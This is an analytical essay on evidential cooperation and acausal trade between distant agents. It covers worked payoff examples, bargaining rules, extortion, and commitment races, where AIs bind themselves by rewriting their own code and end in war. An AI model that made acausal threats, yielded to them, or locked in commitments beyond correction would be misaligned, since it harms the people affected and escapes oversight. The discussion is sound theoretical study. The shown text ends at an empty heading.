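Suppose Ada has a barren planet to spare. Some distant agents, the preservers, want such planets left untouched, and the rest, the settlers, want them filled with life. Ada loses 2 by leaving the planet untouched. Doing so would be worth 6 as a favour to the others if they were all preservers and −6 if they were all settlers. If a share *s* of them are preservers, it is worth 6*s* − 6(1 − *s*), or 12*s* − 6.

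Ada doesn't know how large either group is. She thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, so the favour is equally likely to be worth 3.6 or −3.6, and its expected value is zero. The same is true whenever her average estimate of *s* is one half, however many agents there are. Agents who reason as she does know just as little about what she wants, so she would be giving up 2 for an expected return of zero.

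Evidence that one group is larger would change this. Suppose Ada learns something about how life develops that is three times as likely to be true if preservers are the majority. The probability that *s* is 0.8 rises to 75%, her average estimate of *s* rises to 0.65, and the favour is worth 1.8. It is still not worth doing, because she would give up 2 and get back 1.8, even if her partners were certain to act as she does and guessed equally well about her. For the favour to be worth doing, her estimate of *s* has to be above two thirds. If the evidence were four times as likely, her estimate would be 0.68 and the favour would be worth 2.16, which is barely enough. With an imperfect correlation, she would need stronger evidence.

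Evidence about how much each group cares can help too. If the groups are equally large, but settlers lose only 1 where preservers gain 6, the favour is worth 2.5. (This assumes a common scale for the two groups' gains and losses, which is part of the dispute about terms.)

Ada could also find out which group is larger before acting. If she would also lose 2 by settling the planet, she could then do whatever the majority wants, and the favour would be worth 3.6 in either case. So there may be gains from trade even when every favour she could do today has an expected value of zero. The cancellation objection gives her a good reason not to act on a guess, and also a reason to learn more or leave the decision to someone better informed.

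### How Oesterheld would infer what they want

In his abstract, Oesterheld promises "at least weak evidence" about extraterrestrial values. He tries to get it by narrowing down the agents who matter and then asking what would have shaped them.

Oesterheld first sets aside agents who would not cooperate. Helping an agent benefits Ada only if its reasoning about such problems is correlated with hers. The agent must also care about the state of the world, not just its own acts or feelings, and that concern must extend to places as distant as Ada's region. Others must be able to work out its values and help it, and it must be better off with a compromise than without one. He imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems. Other agents could do little for them, because the mathematicians would probably find every theorem that anyone else could offer.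 Ada can therefore ignore them, however well they reason about acausal trade.

Oesterheld next asks where the remaining agents came from. On conventional views of physics, nearly all agents either evolved or descend from agents that did. This is the best answer to the critic who counts possible minds, because nothing ever produces most of those minds, and Ada doesn't need to know what they would want. Evolution also favours some values over others. A tendency to bear grudges, for example, is useful only to animals that live in groups and can remember who wronged them. Creatures capable of building a civilisation probably had to live together, so Oesterheld is fairly confident that many of them care about satisfying the wishes of at least some others, such as those who would return a favour. He is also confident that few of them care about the Bible or the United States.

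Oesterheld proposes treating human values as a sample and asking, for each one, whether biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce it elsewhere or whether it is an accident of our history. He warns against inventing stories that make every human custom universal. A sample of people who accept his argument would be better still, but there are very few of them. He looked for views that go with one-boxing in Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers and found no correlation above 0.15. On LessWrong, where one-boxers outnumber two-boxers by about ten to one, surveys show that members are rarely conservative and care more about animals than most people in the West do. But early enthusiasts can be unrepresentative, just as a survey of computer users in 1970 would have revealed little about the people who use computers now.

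A more basic problem with this sample is that all of it comes from one planet. Surveying another million people would reveal more about humans but hardly anything about how often creatures like us evolve, so any estimate of that has to rest mostly on the theory of evolution. Even if the theory gives a good estimate, it applies most directly to creatures that evolved. Oesterheld acknowledges that most cooperators may be artificial intelligences or computer emulations of brains, whose values might have changed from those that evolved. And whether the agents he describes are the ones correlated with Ada depends on the earlier dispute about value-sharers.

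### Values about distant things

Ada doesn't need to know everything her partners want, because most of what they want concerns their own surroundings. Oesterheld calls their preferences about remote places and people their "far values". These can differ from what someone wants close to home, as when a parent supports legalising cannabis but would be uncomfortable if her own daughter smoked it. Ada's actions can affect distant agents only through their far values, so she has to guess only those.

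This should make guessing easier. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things abstractly and attend to their central features, so their far values should depend less on details. Oesterheld suggests that other intelligent species would have developed a similar way of thinking, since planning ahead and living in large groups both require it. He cites a 2013 study in which Paul Bain and colleagues asked people what society would be like in 2050 after various changes, such as the legalisation of marijuana or a large increase in the number of atheists. People's support for a change today reliably depended only on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Expected changes in competence, crime or economic development mattered in a few contexts or not at all.

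If this were true of most evolved creatures, Ada could do them a fairly definite favour by making the inhabitants of her region kinder. But the participants were thinking about humans a few decades from now, not aliens. They may also have valued kindness because they expected it to make people happier. Oesterheld notes that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and he offers the study as an illustration rather than a guide to action.

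Even if Ada makes a good guess at Ben's values, she might do something he doesn't want. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in the sense that a future shaped by nearly all of them could still be worthless. If its designers left out our dislike of boredom, for instance, it might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. He was writing about artificial intelligence, but the same could be true of Ada's attempt to help Ben. Oesterheld thinks this is exaggerated, since endless repetition of a pleasant experience is much better than a world full of suffering, though he admits his concern with suffering may influence that judgement. He also points out that Ada's favour needn't suit Ben in particular. If the values of evolved creatures lie close together, a favour that doesn't suit him will probably suit someone else, but if they form small clusters with wide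 gaps between them, it may suit nobody.

The payoff table gives a rough idea of how accurate Ada has to be. If a failed favour does nothing, she needs a better than one in three chance of success. If it does as much harm as a successful one does good, she needs better than two in three, as with the planet. Both thresholds assume perfect correlation. Oesterheld's evidence doesn't show that guesses about particular alien preferences are anywhere near that accurate.

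### What to do when the details are unknown

Oesterheld therefore recommends acts that are useful across a wide range of values. Some require no knowledge of what distant agents want, as long as someone will eventually find out. For example, Ada can support research into what those agents want, or help ensure that her successors are better informed and willing to cooperate. The same approach made sense in the planet example.

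An agent who knows little about the others can still act on what she does know. Many agents may share a concern for welfare, justice or freedom, while each also has loyalties that hardly anyone else shares. Moving resources from those private loyalties to the shared concerns could then leave everyone better off. Oesterheld admits that he can't be sure of this, because some agents may care only about their private concerns and would lose by the exchange. He also accepts part of the cancellation objection, noting that many people like Marxism, Islam and the United States but many others dislike them, so a compromise might give them no weight.

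He recommends pluralism because a compromise between many agents would include many values. A utilitarian, who cares only about welfare, should perhaps give some weight to other things, even if it isn't clear which. He recommends moral reflection because more agents probably want people to act on considered values than on unconsidered ones. But he notes that people may favour reflection partly because each expects it to prove them right. They can't all be right, and discussion sometimes makes people more extreme.

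Oesterheld gives more definite advice about trying to change other people's values. Someone who cares about suffering more than most people do might try to persuade others to worry less about nature and more about suffering. If she does, that is evidence that agents elsewhere with the opposite priorities are pushing the other way, and the two efforts cancel out. Oesterheld therefore concludes that she should usually not promote her values at the expense of those other cooperators hold, unless her society is far from the average among them. She can follow this advice without knowing exactly how common either side is.

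Many people told Oesterheld privately that we should work only for our own values because we are so uncertain. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everyone agreed might reasonably think her values are typical, but people on Earth disagree, and none of them has special reason to think their own are common.

This is a good reply to the objection that other values are too rare to matter, but it is less effective against the objection that we don't understand them. Ada may have no idea how common her values are, but she knows in detail what would satisfy them, and she doesn't know this about Ben's. Oesterheld himself notes that unequal knowledge can make an agent better at serving some values than others. If each agent served the values it understood best, most would serve their own, and there would be no trade.

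### Gloor's rules of thumb

To get around this problem, Lukas Gloor, whose conversation with Oesterheld led to the original proposal, suggested in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* that people should cooperate mainly with value systems they already know from Earth. (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is the older name for ECL.) People can ask supporters of those values what they want, which isn't possible with aliens. If Ada follows this rule, that is evidence that agents elsewhere also help the value systems they know, and some of those agents will have neighbours who share Ada's values.

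Gloor argues that an agent can leave out most value systems without giving up most of the gains from trade. Each partner divides its attention among the value systems it tries to serve, so each one gets a smaller share as their number grows. Working out how best to help three value systems is also much easier than working it out for three hundred. The gains come from priorities that several value systems share and from cases in which one agent is unusually well placed to help another. Ada can find both without a complete list of what everyone in the universe wants.

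Gloor calls his rules "cooperation heuristics". A simple one is to help other value systems when this takes few resources and does them a lot of good, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. His fuller procedure begins by listing the value systems on Earth and weighting them by the number and influence of their interested supporters. One then adjusts the weights for accidents of history, finds out what would help each system most, and looks for ways to make those projects more useful, or less harmful, to the others. To avoid always choosing familiar causes, a person might pick a value system at random every month, spend an hour thinking about how to help it, and act on any idea that is good enough and needs few enough resources.

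He worried that people would follow such rules badly and harm their own aims. He imagined two groups, the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most cooperators share, and the Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual and hard to serve. The Straightforwardists are tempted to think crudely about what would help everyone, because crude thinking favours popular projects, which they like anyway. They expect everyone else to follow the same rule. But the Complicatedists don't share their reason for finding it attractive, so the agreement the Straightforwardists are counting on doesn't exist.

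The Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. Suppose they put all their effort into a popular project that does nothing for them, trusting that agents elsewhere will find out what Complicatedists need. If they never investigate anyone else's unusual needs, they have little reason to expect others to investigate theirs. They are following an easier rule than they think, and the agents correlated with them are probably following it too, so the Complicatedists give up their own priorities and get nothing back.

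Gloor calls this "superrationalizing". Oesterheld uses the same word for the related temptation to decide that other agents would agree with us if they thought more clearly. He can imagine telling himself that environmentalists would support intervening in nature once they understood how much wild animals suffer. But environmentalists could just as easily decide that he would come to love wild nature if he spent more time looking at it, and he wouldn't want them to act on that. Both errors make it dangerous to fill gaps in our knowledge with whatever seems reasonable, because that tends to be what we already wanted.

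Gloor thinks the safest choices are projects that several value systems already support, particularly if they also serve one's own values. But people can often arrange to cooperate on such projects by ordinary means. The larger gains probably come from serving values very different from one's own, where mistakes are also most likely. Gloor said his thinking was quite likely to be wrong in important ways.

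### How specific the favours can be

These methods fall far short of the compromise in the payoff table, where Ada knows what Ben would like done with her region and does much of it. They give her some reason to be considerate towards people with different values, to avoid fighting over those values, and to support things that nearly everyone wants. These are mostly forms of general good conduct. Each distant agent may gain much less from them than the full 6, but Ada may also lose less than 2.

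Ada can be more specific about conflicts she can observe. Oesterheld imagines two local rivals in a prisoner's dilemma who get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both sets of values are equally common among distant cooperators. Even if Ada cares about neither rival, persuading either of them to cooperate adds 1 to the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She knows what both rivals want because she can ask them. She only has to assume that cooperators in the rest of the universe hold similar values in similar proportions.

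More specific favours for unfamiliar agents would have to wait for better evidence. Oesterheld prefers to build an AI that reasons well about decisions and can work out any compromise for itself, partly because it could stop spending resources on partners if it found that there were none. If the theory behind ECL were mistaken, an AI built to directly pursue the values of cooperators across the universe would be much worse than one given our own values.

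## The objection that terms cannot be settled without communication

Suppose Ada and Ben are willing to cooperate, each knows what the other wants, and each one's choice is good evidence about the other's. They still have to decide how much each will do, and they can't settle this by exchanging offers as ordinary traders would.

The original payoff table allowed only one compromise, so the difficulty did not show. Suppose instead that each party can do the other a large favour, which lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 6, or a small one, which lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 2.5. If neither does a favour, each gets 10, as before.

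| | Ben does a large favour | Ben does a small favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada does a large favour** | Ada 14, Ben 14 | Ada 10.5, Ben 15.5 |
| **Ada does a small favour** | Ada 15.5, Ben 10.5 | Ada 12, Ben 12 |

Ada and Ben both gain in all four cases, but each would most like to do a small favour and receive a large one. If both do small favours in the hope of large ones, they each end up with 12 when they could have had 14. If each refuses to help unless promised the larger share, they can't meet both conditions, so both stay at 10. Programs like FairBot don't prevent this, because they show only that two agents can each make help conditional on the other's help, and someone still has to choose the conditions.

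Exact copies can settle terms without communicating, because they will do favours of the same size, and 14 is better than 12. Partners with different values, resources and options can't do this as easily.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among deals. For each possible deal, the rule multiplies together the parties' gains over the fallback point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The deal with the largest product is called the Nash bargaining solution. If *a* and *b* are Ada's and Ben's payoffs and the fallback point is (10, 10), the rule maximises (*a* − 10)(*b* − 10) among deals that leave neither of them below 10.

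If both parties do large favours, the product of their gains is 4 × 4 = 16. If both do small ones, it is 2 × 2 = 4. If one does a large favour and the other a small one, it is 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, because one party gains almost nothing. So the Nash solution is for both to do large favours.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. There should be no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical terms. The deal should not change if someone's payoffs are measured in different units, or if an option the parties would not have chosen anyway is removed. Only Nash's rule meets all four. Game theorists later arrived at the same rule by studying parties who take turns making offers and face a small risk, after each refusal, that the talks will collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero,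 their deal approaches the one Nash's rule selects.

If Ada and Ben each work this out and expect the other to do so, they can settle on large favours without communicating. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point, which people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be one for ECL. He grants that no real bargaining takes place, but argues that agents have to choose a compromise somehow, and that others are likely to find the same rule if it is simple and follows from plausible conditions.

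### Rival rules and different scales

Ada and Ben could agree that they need a rule and still choose different ones. The best-known alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have got from any outcome, so a party with a larger possible gain receives more.

In the favours example both rules lead to 14 each, because the two positions are identical. They can give different results in an unequal case that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong. Suppose Ada has 10 units of a resource and Ben has 5. Every unit that either of them spends on Ada's aims is worth 1 to her. Ben's aims have diminishing returns, so producing *x* for him in either region takes *x*²/2 units. If each spends everything selfishly, Ada gets 10 and Ben gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Ben's aims and the rest on Ada's,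 which gives her 11.31 and him 3.84. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each spends about 2.02 units on Ben's aims, which gives her 10.96 and him 4.02. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result also depends on what counts as the largest possible gain. If one considers only outcomes that leave the other party no worse off than at the fallback point, it is almost the same as the Nash result.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of how it treats agents with a shared goal. Suppose cooperation among three agents produces a surplus of 1, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to their shared goal and half to the third agent's. If all three had wanted different things, each would have got a third. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds. Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on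 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he admits this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The count is weak evidence of what distant agents would choose, since humans wrote all of those papers. Multiplying the agents' gains is simple, which is a better reason to think that others would arrive at the Nash solution.

Choosing the deal with the largest sum of gains would make the result depend on the units. If Ben measured his payoffs on a scale with numbers three times as large, two large favours would give a total of 14 + 42 = 56. A large favour from Ada and a small one from Ben would give 10.5 + 46.5 = 57, so the rule would now pick the deal that is better for Ben, though only his units had changed. The Nash products would all triple, so the same deal would still have the largest product. Armstrong's assumption that a fair deal benefits both sides equally also depends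 on the units, and in his LessWrong series he sets aside the question of how to compare different agents' payoffs.

Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's payoffs so that they vary equally, and then maximising the sum. Treutlein shows that this can leave a cooperator worse off than no deal. In his example, the first player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the second player 3. The second player's only alternative to acting selfishly would harm them both. Their payoffs already vary equally, so the sum is largest when the first player helps and gets nothing back. No rational player would join a compromise on those terms. Even a player who chose a policy before learning much about her situation would need to expect to gain from it.

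However, agents do need some common weighting of their payoffs. Treutlein proves that if payoffs add up across regions and options vary smoothly, agents who maximise different weighted sums miss some of the gains from trade. Suppose that, at the margin, Ada can give up 1 to bring Ben 2, while Ben can give up 1 to bring Ada 1. If Ada gives up 1 more and Ben gives up 1.5 more, each is better off by 0.5. Such improvements remain possible until both trade off her payoffs against his at the same rate. So each has to know the other's rate, or at least arrive at the same one.

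### Bargaining with unknown partners

So far, Ada has known whom she is dealing with, but Treutlein does not assume this in his main model. Each civilisation belongs to one of several types, and its type determines what it wants and what it can do. It knows its own type and estimates how common the other types are, starting from probabilities that all the civilisations share.

If there are very many civilisations, what Ada does in her own region is a tiny part of what matters to her. Whether a compromise benefits her then depends on the earlier calculation about value-sharers, with each type weighted by how common she thinks it is. Doubt about whether agents of some type cooperate has the same effect as believing that type is rarer, so Treutlein doesn't need to model that doubt separately.

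He then asks which deals such agents could consistently expect of one another, using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each agent treats its own act as evidence about the others' acts and sees no better option than the act those beliefs predict.

Treutlein proves that any deal at least as good for everyone as universal selfishness is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash solution therefore qualifies if selfishness is the fallback point, but so do all four outcomes in the favours table. Suppose Ada does a large favour and Ben a small one, which gives her 10.5 and him 15.5. She may believe that if she did anything else, Ben would turn out to be selfish and she would get at most 10, so she accepts the deal. Ben has no reason to object to it.

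This result is the strongest support for the objection. Even if Ada and Ben both accept EDT and agree that their choices are linked, evidential reasoning is compatible with equal terms, very unequal terms or no deal at all. They need some other reason to believe that doing a large favour goes with receiving one. Treutlein hopes that a Schelling point can provide it, but that is a guess about how other minds work, and his theorem doesn't support it. His model also makes the generous assumptions that everyone knows how the situation works and starts from the same probabilities. He doesn't know how much of ECL would still hold without them.

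### What counts as doing nothing

Ada and Ben may also disagree about the fallback point. Suppose Ben can do something for Ada that is worth 1 to her and costs him nothing. She assumes he would do it anyway, so she thinks she would get 11 without a deal. He regards it as part of what he is offering. Suppose also that this act and two large favours produce 29 in total, which they can divide however they like. The Nash solution then gives each of them half the surplus over the fallback point. Ben puts the fallback at 10 each, so he expects them to get 14.5 each. Ada puts it at 11 for herself and 10 for him, so she expects to get 15. Although they apply the same rule, their claims add up to 29.5, which is more than the 29 available.

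The natural fallback point is what would happen if everyone acted selfishly, but Treutlein finds a problem with it when there are more than two parties, because a few of them may do better by making a deal among themselves. In one of his examples, three agents get 3 each if nobody cooperates. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, because the first two can do a lot for the third and it can do little for them. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they would do better to leave the third out. If thousands of agents can split into groups in this way, Ada has to work out which group she belongs to before she can work out its terms.

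Sometimes no deal that improves on acting selfishly is safe from this. In another of his examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 if they all act selfishly. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but the third then gets only 5. Any compromise that leaves all three at least as well off as they would be acting selfishly gives the first two less than 8 each, so both have a reason to abandon it.

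Treutlein suggests a different fallback point, which is the best an agent could get if the others made whatever efficient deals among themselves suited it least. If payoffs add up across regions, some compromise based on this point is safe from breakaway groups. The disadvantage is that the third agent might end up with less than if nobody had ever thought of cooperating. It might reasonably ask why it should accept that as a starting point, and the only answer is that the others can cooperate without it. (An agent could also try to move the fallback point by making threats, which raises the problem of extortion.)

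### Armstrong's double decrease

Disagreement about terms reduces the number of agents who can trade with one another, and this can make the remaining agents give less. Armstrong calls the combined effect a "double decrease".

In his model, each of two agents can raise the other's payoff by any amount *x* by lowering its own by *x*²/2, so each further bit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. If both certainly exist and will cooperate, each gives 1, loses 0.5 by doing so, and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each instead thinks the other exists only with probability *q*, each does best to give only *q*, which lowers its own payoff by *q*²/2. Each expects to receive *q* × *q*, so the expected net gain is *q*²/2. When *q* is 0.5, that gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was under certainty. Each agent is half as likely to receive a gift, and the gift is half as large, so the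 amount it expects to receive falls from 1 to 0.25.

The same thing happens with the two sizes of favour. If Ben is certain to match whatever Ada does, a large favour brings her a net 4 and a small one brings her 2. If there is only a 40% chance that he is there to do so, the large favour brings her an expected 0.4 and the small one 0.5, so she switches to the small one. Ben reasons the same way. A 60% fall in the chance of a partner has cut her expected gain from trade by almost 90%. If the chance falls below 20%, neither favour is worth doing.

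The effect isn't always this severe. Treutlein reproduces it in a model where payoffs rise with the square root of the resources spent. Trade makes each type about 41% better off if it thinks half of all agents are of the other type, but only about 5% better off if it thinks a quarter are. If payoffs instead rise with the logarithm of resources, so that returns diminish much faster, and each agent has a billion units to spend, the gains are about 93% and 30%. An agent with such payoffs loses very little by giving up a large share of its resources, so it remains generous even to partners it thinks are uncommon.

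Armstrong also accepted that losing members need not shrink a network's gains so sharply if the remaining partners are certain to exist and each favour helps only one of them. In that case, halving the number of partners halves the gain. Losing members does more damage when one act can serve several partners. In his example on LessWrong, one agent likes staples, another likes green things, and both can make green staples. If one of them does not exist, everyone else has less reason to make the staples green, or to make staples at all.

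Agents that fail to trade because their ideas of fairness don't match are as useless to each other as if they didn't exist, so the double decrease applies to them too. In his LessWrong post on unusual agents, Armstrong grants that there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is odd enough and wants sufficiently different things. But he also thinks there might be so many possible partners that a lot of trade happens anyway. He had expected the difficulties to be mainly theoretical, but came to think that most of them are practical.

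### Deals from before the agents existed

Agents could settle terms by imagining a deal that all possible agents made before any of them existed. None would yet know its own values, so they could agree to maximise a single function that gave some weight to every set of values. Ada would then not need to bargain with Ben, because both would already be parties to the same agreement.

Armstrong doubts that an existing agent has any reason to honour such a deal. Suppose a trustworthy being tells Ada that she had an even chance of being born with completely different values. If she could have negotiated beforehand, she might have promised to give those values some weight in return for a similar promise. But she never had the chance, and she would now be sacrificing something for someone who doesn't exist and can't return the favour. Armstrong compares this to insurance that always arrives too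 late. He thinks the earlier example of the predictor's coin is different because a player who exists before the toss can profit by adopting a policy of paying.

He allows that Ada might have a reason to comply if she could be a simulation that someone is running to negotiate the deal, or if a large network of agents enforced it. He also allows that if the agents with other values exist somewhere, and she cares about what happens there, she can trade with them in the usual way. A strict follower of UDT may reply that she should choose her policy as if she didn't yet know which values she would have. That would give her a reason to honour the deal, but she and Ben would still need to put the same probabilities on every possible set of values, and nobody has explained how they would come to do so.

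### A commitment everyone could make

Defenders of ECL reply that agents need not match one concrete favour with another. Each agent could instead commit to doing its best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with. Ada and Ben have different resources and options, but they face nearly the same decision about whether to make this commitment. If Ada makes it, that is evidence that Ben does too, even if what he then does in his region is nothing like what she does in hers.

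The reply assumes that the commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of, that they can make it, and that they are in similar enough positions when they decide whether to make it. Its supporters admit that uncertainty about terms reduces the value of ECL, and they know of unpublished arguments that differences in agents' options make it irrelevant, but they think enough value remains for it to matter. The proposal resembles Finnveden's, in which the correlated act is following a procedure, but it requires less at the outset because agents can leave the details to successors who know more.

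The reply doesn't specify how to combine the values. "Combined values" could mean the Nash solution, a sum on some common scale or something else, and the fallback point is still unclear. But under Armstrong's cost model, rough agreement may be enough. If Ada gives 1.1 and Ben gives 0.9, when each should have given 1, their joint gain falls only from 1 to 0.99. It is divided much less evenly, with about 0.3 going to Ada and 0.7 to Ben, but both still benefit. If Ada gives the full 1, she loses only if Ben gives less than half of that. So the reply can still work if they disagree moderately about weights, but not if Ben thinks her values should hardly count.

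DiGiovanni thinks the reply has some plausibility and counts somewhat in favour of ECL, but he has a more basic doubt about whether intending to help others is the same as making one's future self do it. Suppose Ada decides on Monday that she will benefit everyone's values. On Tuesday she can give up 2 to do a large favour for distant agents. It is unclear whether doing so would be evidence that agents like her made a real commitment on Monday.

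He suspects not. On Tuesday she faces a particular decision in a particular situation, so her choice is mainly evidence about what similar agents do when they face that decision. She also knows how she is deciding. If she is still asking what would best serve her own values, rather than simply carrying out Monday's plan, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether Monday's commitment was binding. Ben's situation on Tuesday may be nothing like hers, so she must again ask which of his acts corresponds to her favour, a question the abstract commitment was supposed to make unnecessary.

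Ada could try to make a lasting change to herself on Monday, for example by spending time among people with different values. DiGiovanni is wary of this too. An ideal agent could adopt new values on the condition that it would return to its old ones if it found a mistake in the argument for changing them. People can't do that, and the argument for ECL is complicated enough that he might well change his mind about it. Such steps might also produce something far weaker than the commitment in the reply, and the more specific they are, the less they resemble anything Ben would be deciding about.

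The strength of DiGiovanni's objection depends on what kind of agent Ada is. Treutlein assumes that agents can bind themselves to a compromise, or that they never learn enough to want to leave it. If Ada is a program that can rewrite its own decision procedure, she can commit herself on Monday so that she has no new choice to make on Tuesday, and the objection is much weaker. If she is a person, she has to decide again each time a favour comes due, and each time she needs a reason to think that Ben is doing something comparable.

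## The objection that willingness to trade invites extortion

Ada is willing to change how she runs her region because of what she expects a distant agent to do. If the prospect of a favour can move her, the prospect of harm presumably can too. Ben could then get more from her by becoming the sort of agent who makes things worse unless she serves him. A causalist doesn't have this problem with isolated agents, because she treats their actions as settled. So a critic can grant Dependence and still deny Gain by arguing that Ada would be better off ignoring Ben.

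Defenders of acausal trade accept part of this objection. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Roko's basilisk* says that an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat.

### Offers and threats

Suppose Ben can also spoil his own region in a way Ada finds horrible, lowering her payoff by 5 and his by 1. He wants a service from her that would raise his payoff by 2 and lower hers by 2.

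| Outcome | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both are selfish (the fallback point) | 10 | 10 |
| Both compromise | 14 | 14 |
| Ada yields to Ben's threat | 8 | 12 |
| Ada refuses and Ben carries out his threat | 5 | 9 |

If Ada turns down an offer, she still gets 10. If she refuses to yield to a threat, Ben makes himself worse off to push her below 10. Even if she yields, she ends up with less than if he had never thought of her. She therefore has reason to prefer that traders exist and threateners don't.

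This distinction is clear only if the fallback point is clear. Suppose Ben will refrain from building a vast monument that Ada hates if she does him a favour. His proposal is an offer if he would have built the monument for his own pleasure, but a threat if he only considered building it because she hates it. Ada can't visit his region, so she has to work out what he would have done had he never thought of her, and his behaviour towards her is the same in both cases.

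Ada and Ben may also disagree in good faith. In their earlier dispute about the fallback point, Ben would think he was merely declining to trade by withholding his free favour, while Ada would think he was withholding it to pressure her. Anyone who resolves to accept offers and refuse threats therefore needs a way to settle the dispute about terms.

### The threatener's calculation

Let *y* be the probability that Ada yields. Ben gains 2 if she does and loses 1 if he has to carry out the threat, so his expected gain is 2*y* − (1 − *y*), or 3*y* − 1. This is positive only if *y* is above one third. If he can predict that she will refuse, he expects to lose 1 by threatening her, so he has no motive to do it. She then gets 10 and loses nothing by being prepared to refuse.

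The standard reply is that agents can make all the beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, which Yudkowsky called an "obvious equilibrium" in 2010. UDT seems well suited to this equilibrium because agents who follow it rank whole policies. Once Ben has threatened Ada, refusing gets her 5 and yielding gets her 8, but a policy of refusing gets her 10 if he foresees it. However, *Roko's basilisk* acknowledges that UDT is not fully formalised and that nobody has defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nobody has proved that UDT gives in to blackmail, either.

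Ben could try to use fewer resources on his threats. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, suggests that a threatener might carry out its threats in only a small, randomly chosen share of universes. But this also makes the threat less frightening. Yielding lowers Ada's payoff by 2, so she will yield only if she expects to lose more than 2 by refusing, which means Ben has to carry out more than 40% of his threats. At 40%, a refusal lowers his payoff by 0.4 on average, and he benefits from threatening her once *y* is above one sixth. Ada therefore has to refuse more dependably to deter these threats, but Ben still doesn't benefit from threatening someone who is certain to refuse.

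### When refusal does not deter

Ben may be unable to tell whether Ada would refuse. Suppose he threatens her whenever he predicts that she will yield, and his predictions are right with probability *a*, whether she is a yielder or a refuser. A yielder then expects to lose 2*a*, and a refuser expects to lose 5(1 − *a*) because Ben sometimes mistakes her for a yielder. Refusing is the better policy only if *a* is above five sevenths, or about 71%. If his threat would lower her payoff by 100 instead of 5, he would have to be right more than 98% of the time for refusing to be better.

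He may also know how agents like Ada tend to act without knowing anything about her in particular. If 40% of them yield and he can't tell which, he expects to gain 0.2 by threatening each one, so he threatens them all. Ada refuses and gets 5. Her firmness helps her only if it is evidence that enough others like her are firm to bring the share of yielders below a third. In that case, the refusal policy relies on correlation as well as prediction.

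Ben may have bound himself to the threat before asking whether it would work. A predictable refusal deters only agents who check how Ada will respond before they commit. If Ada made an exception for threateners who had already bound themselves, every threatener would have a reason to bind himself early. She therefore has to refuse them too, and occasionally accept the 5.

Finally, Ben may enjoy carrying out the threat. If spoiling his region raises his payoff by 1, he will do it however firm Ada is. But then it isn't a threat, because he is only doing what he does when he is selfish. Without a deal, she gets 5 and he gets 11. If she does him the service in return for his restraint, she gets 8 and he gets 12, so both gain, as in any other trade. But this gives Ben a reason to acquire the taste, or to create successors who have it. Ada could decide to treat tastes that agents acquire for bargaining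 purposes as threats, but she would need to know how Ben came to have his values as well as what they are.

### Commitment races

If Ben can gain by binding himself before he thinks about Ada, she can gain by binding herself before she thinks about him. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when everyone reasons this way. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how they came to face those options. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputations.

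One of his examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because her opponent must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to the order in which an agent learns things and makes decisions, so it applies even though Ada and Ben share no clock and neither can see the other's steering wheel. If Ada works out Ben's commitment before making her own, she will adjust to his, so she is tempted to commit while she is still ignorant. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this worse, because agents who model one another can see one another's reasoning. They can't bluff, and they are under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. Each agent does better by stopping early, even though they would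 all do better if everyone learnt more first.

Agents that punish bullies can end up in a disaster even if none of them means to bully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they learn about each other and find they are locked into all-out war. The disagreement can be small, as in the earlier example where Ada and Ben had unequal resources. The two rules differed by only 0.35 of her payoff and 0.18 of his, and either of them could accept the other's rule and still do better than with no deal.

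Kokotajlo replies to the objection that clever agents might foresee this by saying that the incentive pushes them to commit before they are clever enough. Another objection is that people seldom ruin one another in this way. He answers that people find it hard to make lifelong commitments at will, whereas a program can bind itself by altering its own code, and that people do make brutal threats where there is no law. When he first learnt about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to anything. He wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but in September 2020 he added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about.

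### Limiting the damage

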